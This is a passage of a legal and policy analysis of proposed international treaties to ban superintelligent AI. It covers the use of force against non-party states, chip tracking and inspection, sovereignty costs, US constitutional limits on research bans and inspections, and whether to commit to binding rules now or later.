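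Article I is broader and says that each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent ASI development in non-party states. This is compatible with Article 34 because the duty falls on the parties, not on B. But if "reasonable" covers an illegal airstrike, a party that lent its airbases would share responsibility for the illegality. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of other rules of international law, so a tribunal would probably read "reasonable" to mean lawful. A cautious party could also choose merely not to impede the measures. Negotiators could avoid the argument by writing "lawful" into the text.

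Country B would still have duties under general law. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that most international rules are general or flexible enough to cover new technologies. One of these rules is due diligence, which HCSS also lists. It requires a state not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm the rights of other states. The coalition could argue that B breaches this duty by hosting a project that endangers everyone, but it would have to show that the danger was serious and foreseeable, which B would dispute. If the argument succeeded, the coalition could take countermeasures but still could not use force.

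The coalition would also need to be careful how it persuaded B to join. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state agreed to it because of a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. Economic pressure does not make a treaty void. The states that negotiated the Convention condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration but left it out of the article. The sanctions that Scher and colleagues suggest for reluctant states would therefore not make B's ratification void.

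*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from the drafters' side on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes that the major powers warn any hold-out that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives and were ready to act in self-defence. It says this openness would reduce the risk of miscalculation. The warning is formally against building superintelligence, not against refusing to sign, but a government that signed the week after receiving it could claim coercion. The claim's success would depend on whether the threatened strike would have been lawful.

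### Force and the dispute over anticipatory self-defence

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on Future of Citizenship, a blog on AI and citizenship law, discusses when international law permits force to stop rogue AI. The Latin phrase *pacta sunt servanda* is the rule that states must keep their agreements. For a treaty like MIRI's, the answer depends on whether an AI is already attacking people or someone is only building it. If a state's AI system attacked another country on the scale of a military assault, that country could lawfully defend itself, whether a person or a machine had started the attack. Article XII of MIRI's treaty would apply much earlier, when the system might not exist yet.

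Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against any state. The Charter allows force only when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence under Article 51. MIRI's draft cites Article 51 and concludes that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", a condition the draft omits. Training a model on one's own territory is not an armed attack. The draft also requires the attacking state to publish a statement of its reasons, whereas Article 51 requires an immediate report to the Security Council.

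States and lawyers have argued for decades about how literally to read the condition. Some hold that a state must wait until an attack has begun. Many others accept force against an imminent attack and often cite the *Caroline* affair, in which British forces destroyed an American boat in 1837. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004, a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted self-defence against imminent attacks, but said that a state facing a more distant threat should go to the Security Council. The International Court of Justice has left the question open.

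Few states have accepted a right to use force against dangers that are not yet imminent. The closest precedent for a strike on a data centre is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel claimed self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this case in their commentary on Article XII.

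Some scholars would relax the rule. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, a law review article, defends some uses of force against grave threats that are not imminent, a position its summary calls "highly provocative". The argument is based on defenders using AI to plan better and more humane operations. This does not show that someone else's AI project is an attack, so the article supports the drafters less than its conclusion might suggest.

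A better argument for the drafters rests on the meaning of "imminent". The British government and some others consider whether a state would have another opportunity to stop an attack, as well as how soon the attack might come. If a superintelligence could not be stopped once it existed, the last opportunity would be during training. The argument is plausible, but it stretches a rule that those governments developed for terrorists who were planning to kill people. Country B's engineers might intend only to build a profitable product. The law of self-defence does not treat an accident like an attack, even if the accident kills as many people.

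International law has a separate plea for emergencies, called necessity. It can excuse a breach that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, even if the other state has done nothing wrong. That fits the drafters' fear much better. But under the International Law Commission's articles, necessity cannot excuse a violation of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. It might cover a cyber operation that paused B's project without causing damage.

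Necessity also has a different meaning in the law of self-defence, where it limits what a victim may do. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, describes the test as whether the victim has any reasonable alternative to armed force. Article XII fits this test fairly well because it makes force a last resort and lists milder steps to try first. It does not help answer the earlier question of whether an armed attack has occurred.

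Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These episodes show that states use force against weapons programmes, but not that the force was lawful, and states contested the legality of both bombing campaigns. Recent events make the gap between law and practice look wider. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* points to American strikes on boats in the Caribbean from September 2025 and the raid on Caracas in January 2026, and argues that such actions are creating a new operational norm. If that is right, a threat to bomb a data centre becomes more believable, but other governments would also have more reason to fear that a powerful state might use Article XII as a pretext,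 although the draft forbids regime change and annexation.

The draft's rules on civilian harm need work too. Attackers must limit it "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter and prohibits attacks if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Scher and colleagues chose not to require data centres to be far from cities, partly because they think attackers could disable the centres without much collateral damage. In *Data Centers at War*, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) warn that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in war. MIRI's treaty would be a good opportunity to make those decisions, because it already requires governments to gather chips at declared sites.

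The Security Council could provide a sounder legal basis. It can act against a threat to the peace without waiting for an armed attack, and its binding decisions apply to states that never joined the treaty. In 2004 it required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and in 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, but MIRI's plan already assumes that two of them, the United States and China, agree that ASI must be stopped. If Russia, France and Britain agreed as well, the coalition could get the Council's authority to act against B and would hardly need Article XII. Without their agreement, a strike on B would be very hard to defend legally.

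### Whether major powers would accept the restriction

The remaining objections concern the idea of an AI treaty more than the articles of any draft. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager compare ways of governing technologies with military uses. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also argue that verifying limits on advanced AI may pose problems that have no technical solution.

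The precedents in MIRI's draft do not obviously show that its treaty could be enforced. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, but armies had many other ways to disable an enemy. The 1974 cap on underground nuclear tests left both superpowers with enormous arsenals. By agreeing to the treaty, a government that expected to control superintelligence might be giving up something it could not replace.

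The drafters reply that no government could control superintelligent AI. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the race is towards suicide rather than military dominance, so leaders who understood the danger would want to comply and would help to enforce the ban. On this view, Emery-Xu and colleagues' generalisation does not apply, because a machine that kills its owner is not a useful weapon. According to the same page, though, a leader might gamble if AI seemed to offer a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The reply therefore depends on what governments believe, which a treaty's text cannot settle. It is also weaker for large training runs that would produce only a better commercial or military system, which the draft would also ban.

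Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a non-proliferation regime with norms on use, which they call "NPT+", the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. They also want governments to reconsider an international monopoly, an idea that many scholars and policymakers favoured early in the nuclear era. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though states might have to give up some sovereignty. Bilge's joint laboratory is similar to this monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible.

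### The nuclear comparison

Lauren Kahn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations think even the non-proliferation model is a mistake. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, while the main geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. A state either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude bomb changes the state's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

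Kahn and Horowitz's most important argument about enforcement is that the nuclear regime is an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. AI chips come close, since a few firms dominate their design and manufacture, but Kahn and Horowitz note reports of large-scale smuggling to China and expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually. They would rather build on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

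Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to track chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines they require, and two or three firms dominate memory production. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Smuggling under today's export controls shows how much money can be made by breaking the rules, but it does not prove that tracking would fail, because export controls mostly regulate sales across borders and are less demanding than the proposed system.

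The two sides partly agree that enforcement could become harder. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain and that tracking becomes harder as chips spread. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 compute cap treaty, warned in Persuasion in June 2026 that within a few years superintelligence might take so few resources to develop that monitoring would be impossible. He concludes that states should agree a ban soon. A sceptic could instead conclude that a permanent treaty should not depend on a temporary bottleneck.

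Kahn and Horowitz's objection about gradual value is weaker against an ASI ban than against a broad attempt to stop the spread of AI. They accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, although in 2025 they called the concept ambiguous and unproven. MIRI's ban is aimed at that possibility. But its computation limits also cover much ordinary AI, to which the objection still applies.

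Other writers disagree about whether nuclear inspection is a good precedent for AI. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for a dedicated AI institution, because states created it when nuclear technology exposed the limits of national regulation. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejects the comparison, although it describes the agency's safeguards as extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. It also says that the agency helped to reverse most of the violations it discovered, with North Korea the exception. Inspection can evidently work when inspectors know what to look for and states let them in, but it is unclear whether they could recognise a forbidden training run as reliably as diverted uranium. A later essay in AI Frontiers proposes that, under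 a slowdown deal, the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for cheat-proof technology.

### Whether law can prevent extinction

The broadest dispute began with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. It calls for a law to halt the growth of AI capabilities, with the specialised chips held in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. A critic on the internet forum LessWrong replied that international law cannot do this because it is largely a fiction when states' interests diverge sharply. North Korea joined the NPT and built a bomb anyway. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded.

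The Ukrainian case is weaker evidence against enforceability than it looks, because the 1994 memorandum contained no inspections or penalties. It provided for consultations and, if nuclear weapons were involved, an appeal to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A treaty with real remedies might do better, but the case still gives states reason to doubt that others will fight on their behalf.

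A commenter pointed out that North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after joining the NPT. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts a forecast by the US defence secretary Robert McNamara that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany were on his list and still have none. The treaty is not the only reason, since American security guarantees probably influenced some of their decisions. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty together during the Cold War, which shows that rivals can cooperate against a danger they both recognise.

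The critic also argued that both superpowers expected to lose a nuclear war, while the first country to build superintelligence might expect to win outright. Even if that expectation is wrong, governments act on what they believe, and experts have not reached a consensus that could change governments' minds. Commenters answered that mass unemployment or a serious accident might change them. The drafters also rely on governments changing their minds.

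The critic also fears that a flawed treaty would be worse than none, because careful companies would stop while authoritarian governments carried on in secret. The critic's example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and violated the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975 until the early 1990s. That convention has no inspectorate, so its failure is a strong argument against an AI treaty based on trust. If the United States and China allow inspections, it is a weaker argument against MIRI's text, which provides for inspectors, chip registers and whistleblower protection.

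## What the drafts would cost states in sovereignty and domestic law

The inspectors and chip registers in MIRI's drafts would make cheating harder, but they would also intrude on matters that governments usually control. A government that ratified the longer draft would let foreign officials into its data centres, allow an international body to decide which research was too dangerous, and accept rule changes on which it had no vote.

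### What a party would give up

The table compares the agreement by Scher and colleagues with the less demanding 2023 draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

| Decision | MIRI's longer draft | Compute cap treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a large model | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve runs above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | States regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴ |
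| Where to keep AI chips | Declared sites under continuous monitoring for any group above 16 H100s | States report "large concentrations" themselves |
| What research to allow | An international division classes sensitive research as controlled or banned | No separate limits on research |
| Who may enter a site | Up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country | Parties negotiate later about outside investigators |
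| Where to set the limits | A technical body proposes changes; the United States and China can each veto them | A future agency adjusts them |

The review by Scholefield and colleagues gives the compute cap treaty's limit as 10²¹ FLOP, but in the published text that figure only triggers regulation. The draft also requires governments to report "large concentrations" of chips but, as an early reader pointed out, never defines the term, so each government could largely decide for itself what to declare.

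MIRI's draft lets private owners keep their chips but restricts what they can do with them. A company could keep a large data centre in place, but might have to move smaller groups of chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. Any transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. The draft also mentions devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely, which would allow the United States and China, acting together, to shut down computers in other countries.

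Many military and intelligence data centres would exceed the limit of 16 H100s. To protect secrets at these sites, the technical body could rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might think this unfair. This arrangement would also mean fewer visits to the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

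The biggest loss of control for most states is in Article XIV of MIRI's draft, which lets the Executive Council amend the agreement by consensus among its own members. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. Under the default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it. States that joined the agreement would waive that protection in advance.

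Nuclear history suggests that governments would bargain some of these demands down. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), IAEA inspectors have no unconditional right to enter any location they choose, and states repeatedly objected to monitoring that would have required new national laws. The resulting compromises still tended to be highly reliable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a lighter approach, in which inspectors would visit only the largest data centres and could check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. This would protect trade secrets better, but Scher and colleagues think secure remote monitoring may need two to five more years of development.

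Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, especially when they cannot physically halt one another's AI development. Governments may also change their minds about AI's dangers and benefits faster than they do in other fields.

### The costs that MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American technological lead, risking leaks through verification, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They consider all this preferable to a race towards superintelligence.

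The American lead over China is short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Finke uses a 2026 estimate of seven months. Washington might still value the lead highly because, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a small lead could grow much larger if more capable AI speeds up further development.

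The risk of leaks comes partly from the drafting. Before a monitored training run, a developer must submit its code and give the technical body supervised access to its data. Inspectors may not remove storage devices, and the body must guard against copying and unauthorised disclosure. But Article X also requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, this would give both governments the training code of a French or Japanese company, and give China the code of American companies. Negotiators could limit the sharing to what each government needs to judge compliance, but each might then suspect the body of withholding information.

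MIRI's list of costs has no figure for the losses to industry, but it gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100 chips, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, a data centre with 100,000 of them would contain about $3.1 billion worth of chips. The owner could still sell access to existing models but would need permission to train a better one on those chips. Chipmakers would lose too, because the Executive Council could cap annual production.

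The concession about authoritarianism applies to people as well as companies. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in any member country, and the technical body could track the jobs of those who had worked on restricted topics. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reason to fear the race, but researchers would still need protection from governments that used the treaty's powers to punish them for criticism. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency, which would have to come mostly from national law.

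### Getting a treaty through the US Senate and Congress

In 2025 the US government publicly rejected global governance of AI. Even if a president wanted an AI treaty, the Senate could block it. The Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, as The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement* explains, so 34 votes against would be enough if all 100 senators voted.

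The Senate's record on comparable agreements is mixed. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, but rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999. The Heritage Foundation's *Key Treaties That Threaten American Sovereignty* urges senators to keep opposing such agreements. Hathaway (2008) describes in the *Yale Law Journal* how a small but determined opposition held up the Law of the Sea Convention for more than a decade. MIRI's agreement would probably be harder to get through the Senate than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the chemical industry strongly supported that treaty, whereas MIRI's would stop the leading AI companies from training new frontier models.

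A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, either alone or with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Nixon (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Senate-approved treaties make up a shrinking share of American commitments abroad. An agreement made by the president alone is easy to undo. Lawfare, a legal publication, recounts how Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. MIRI's agreement would work badly if the president alone made it, because other countries would be halting their AI projects while relying on a promise that might not outlast the next election.

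These accounts deal with treaties in general, not with AI drafts. MIRI's text would need Congress to act whichever route the president chose, because it requires penalties for forbidden research, and only Congress can create federal crimes and fund enforcement. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion about domestic AI rules, because the American major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. They also warn that the ordinary process for making regulations may be too slow for AI.

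Congress would also have to move quickly. It passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention about eighteen months after the Senate vote, but MIRI's draft gives parties only 120 days to register and gather their chips. It would be safest to pass the AI treaty's implementing law before ratifying the treaty.

If the technical body lowered a training limit in an emergency, the new limit might not bind American companies. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol as enforceable American law, partly because Congress might not be able to delegate lawmaking to an international body. Congress could instruct a US agency to adopt each new limit, but an emergency change would then have to wait for the agency.

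### Banning research and publication

Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Parties may not fund, teach or publish anything in the banned category. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think them necessary because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limits on computation.

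*Governing AI R&D*, by Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, the MIRI agreement's lead author, is the best legal analysis. It examines domestic licensing and secrecy rules rather than a treaty, but a treaty would face much the same constitutional obstacles, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution's protections for individuals.

Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would lead to a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed that test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

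The US government had more success in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the injunction. Mark and Scher think the precedent is weaker for AI than it looks, because the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do. They expect courts to uphold a ban on AI research only if there is hard evidence of danger, which would be difficult to produce before the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

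Limits on training have a better chance in court. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because researchers write and discuss them, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. They think a licensing system could be lawful even if it restricted speech, as long as it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government had to justify each refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on some forms of advice to terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent, which suggests that judges may accept less certain dangers in this kind of case.

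MIRI's approval procedure lacks these safeguards. It sets no deadline for the American and Chinese inspectors, does not require either to explain a refusal, and provides no appeal. An American company turned down by a Chinese inspector would have a serious complaint if a court regarded its training code as speech. Congress could add standards and a right to appeal in American courts, but other parties might not accept a treaty that let an American judge overrule the inspectors.

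Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. If a U.S. court struck down the research ban as unconstitutional, the government would have to breach the treaty to obey the ruling, unless it had secured an exception when it ratified.

### Inspecting private companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of business premises. Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention relied on it in the 1990s. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* objects that inspectors could demand entry to almost any site in the country, even one unconnected to chemicals. Rotunda, writing soon after the Senate vote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, was surprised that liberals supported the treaty, since they might have been expected to defend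 the Fourth Amendment.

In *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), the U.S. Department of Justice expected most companies to consent to inspections. If one refused, officials would usually ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which requires reasonable inspection standards but no evidence of wrongdoing. For an undeclared site, they might need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to suspect a violation. Congress largely followed this approach. The implementing law, published on GovInfo, requires a judge to issue an administrative warrant promptly once the government has shown, among other things, that the treaty is in force and covers the site.

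This reasoning would probably support routine inspections of declared data centres, although none of these sources discusses AI. But the reasoning depends partly on chemical manufacturing already having been heavily regulated, which is less true of AI. The Supreme Court has also read the category of closely regulated industries narrowly. In 2015 it said it had recognised only four, including firearms dealing and mining.

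Challenge inspections would be the main legal problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government may take account of its constitutional duties on searches when it grants access. The Department of Justice concluded that the United States would remain in full compliance with the convention even if the Fourth Amendment prevented an inspection. MIRI's draft has no such clause, and its 24-hour deadline for access applies even if a judge finds too little evidence for a warrant. Copying the convention's clause would solve the legal problem, but it would also let a judge keep inspectors out of the undeclared sites that matter most.

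American politicians might want even wider exceptions. When Congress implemented the chemical weapons treaty, it allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A similar power in an AI treaty would reassure the Pentagon, but it would worry other governments.

Companies could also ask for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its power to take property to centralise chips. They do not say whether stationing permanent inspectors would count as a taking. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers access to farms, but said ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not require compensation. The drafters' best domestic precedent for permanent inspectors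 is the nuclear industry, where the federal regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.

### States without frontier developers

Governments without leading AI companies have a different worry, that they will miss out on AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reports that many people in developing countries fear this more than AI's misuse. He cites a UN advisory body, for which he was principal researcher, that examined the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. The seven wealthy democracies of the G7 belonged to all of these efforts, while more than a hundred states belonged to none.

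A cap on computation could make this gap permanent. Under MIRI's draft, developers could keep using existing models above the main limit, but a country that had none could not train one while the limit lasted. It would also need the consent of both the United States and China to import equipment for making AI chips. India has refused to join the NPT partly because that treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all others, and it could object to MIRI's draft on similar grounds.

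The comparison with the NPT is somewhat unfair to MIRI's draft. The training limits would apply to American and Chinese companies too, so they could not use larger training runs to pull further ahead. Anyone can download some of the older models, and the members of the Executive Council would pay the regular budget. A country with no prospect of building frontier AI might give up very little in practice, while one that hoped to catch up, such as India or France, would give up much more.

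The drafts offer these states few firm benefits. MIRI's preamble mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, and parties could normally buy chips, but no article requires anyone to share models or income. Article VII of the compute cap treaty commits parties to work in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but does not specify what they would share or who would pay. One early reader suspected, but was not sure, that the clause might make certain countries less likely to agree. Governments with profitable AI companies could fear open-ended costs, while poorer ones might regard the clause as an empty promise.

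*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests an international agency that would carry out inspections and promote access and benefit-sharing. The IAEA has a similar dual role, helping states with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they do not divert it to weapons. Benefit-sharing would give poorer countries a reason to support the inspectors, but only if richer countries funded it.

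Some lawyers think weaker states need a treaty most. In *Regulating AI Across Borders*, Ullah and Sohail (2025), two legal scholars from Pakistan, argue that a few companies and governments already make the rules for everyone else, which they call a new form of digital colonialism. They say a binding treaty could stop companies from moving to countries with weak laws and give the Global South a formal role in making the rules. The treaty they have in mind would cover rights and accountability, with different levels of obligation, rather than cap computation. They want every country, not only the powerful ones, to help set the standards, so MIRI's two-member council would not satisfy them.

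### Control with and without a treaty

Sovereignty includes the right to make binding promises. In 1923, Germany argued that its sovereignty prevented it from giving up its right to close the Kiel Canal to certain ships. The Permanent Court of International Justice replied that the right to enter into international engagements was itself "an attribute of State sovereignty". Similarly, MIRI's withdrawal clause describes leaving the agreement as an exercise of national sovereignty. A state therefore remains sovereign when it accepts inspectors. The treaty may still be a bad bargain, and the argument is weaker for amendments that a state had not seen when it agreed to be bound.

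Finke argues that governments care less about sovereignty the more they fear the alternative. They accepted an unprecedented degree of international control over nuclear materials because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at a third or more. Finke assumes that states negotiating an AI agreement would be about as worried as governments were in the 1960s. If they were not, it would be hard to persuade them to accept the intrusions in MIRI's draft.

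States may also lose control without a treaty. Chesterman thinks AI is moving economic and, increasingly, political power from governments to companies. By 2022, all but three of the dozens of significant models in one Stanford survey came from industry. He compares technology companies to the East India Company, which once controlled half of world trade and had its own army, though he adds that they have less economic and military power than it did.

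A rival government could be a greater threat than a company. Patell and Guest doubt that the United States could necessarily dominate other countries if it alone acquired AI that outperformed people at most or all cognitive tasks, but they think those countries might fear for their survival and attack first. The United States could promise restraint, but the promise would be hard to believe, because a government planning aggression could make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. Limits that inspectors could verify in advance would reduce the need for trust. Under MIRI's draft, though, smaller states would still have to trust the United States and China to apply the rules to themselves.

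## Whether binding commitments would come too early, and how states could leave

A government that accepts foreign inspectors and a cap on AI training has to consider when to commit and whether it could reverse the decision. Committing early is less risky if the parties can later change the rules or leave.

### The case against early rules

While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time people do know, it may be too entrenched to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a chapter on treaty design, Villalobos and Maas use it to explain why a single detailed treaty on AI might be a mistake. They warn that hurried compromises could lock in poor rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend.

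The law on chemical weapons partly supports them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of poisonous gases and "analogous" substances, and this brief wording covered nerve agents that had not yet been invented. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 runs to more than 200 pages and lists the chemicals that states must declare. After attackers used a novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, governments had to use a formal procedure to add novichoks to the list, and needed the cooperation of Russia, where Soviet chemists had invented these agents. But the convention already prohibited the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the gap affected declarations and inspections more than the ban itself.

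Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that attempts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies. He distinguishes flexible wording that tends to produce consensus from wording that leads to disputes. On this view, a general duty not to build superintelligence might outlast any cap on computation if governments understood the duty in roughly the same way. The private drafts give little reason yet to expect that they would. A treaty could contain both a general ban and specific numerical limits, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

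Early negotiations can also produce a weak treaty. If governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, they may agree only on terms that require very little of them. Villalobos and Maas fear that a weak treaty would create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions.

Soft law (declarations and codes that do not legally bind states) is faster to agree on than a treaty. Between October 2023 and May 2024, governments agreed on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Writers for the American foreign policy think tank the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judge that binding US-Chinese agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. They propose that each country reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does, while the two exchange information about safety practices. In 2024, a UN advisory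 body also declined to recommend a new AI agency at that stage.

Diplomats who spend years on a treaty have less time for soft-law work such as comparing safety tests. But governments that have compared these tests will find it easier to write a treaty clause about them. Soft law also does little to help a government that wants to slow down but fears that its rival will not.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to AI arms control itself, not just its timing. They stress that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States, China and others are investing heavily in it. Governments that share their view would be no more willing to sign a treaty in ten years, and a better exit clause would probably not persuade them.

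### The case against waiting

Arms control treaties have usually taken a long time. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only on the number of inspections per year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a partial ban that allowed underground tests. States did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

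States may not have that much time to negotiate an AI treaty. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. States concluded the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer unusually quickly, but it still took nine months of formal negotiation and more than a year after that to enter into force. Amodei's forecast could easily be wrong, but even five years would be shorter than the START negotiations.

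Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that AI development should slow. Amodei also wanted independent auditors to check companies' safety standards, and governments to cooperate on rules. Companies can start to slow down before any parliament acts, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, explain that the proposals depend on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. They list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year.

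A voluntary slowdown is also very easy to leave, because a company that suspects a rival of cheating can resume at once, without giving notice or reasons. Governments would need to adopt the proposal for it to last.

International lawyers responded within days. On 16 September, Koh and Walton argued that the company leaders' warnings made international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. They supported the idea of regulation but did not endorse any of the private drafts. A day later, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) similarly argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. The nuclear precedent shows that governments can do this,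 but also that it can be slow. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs.

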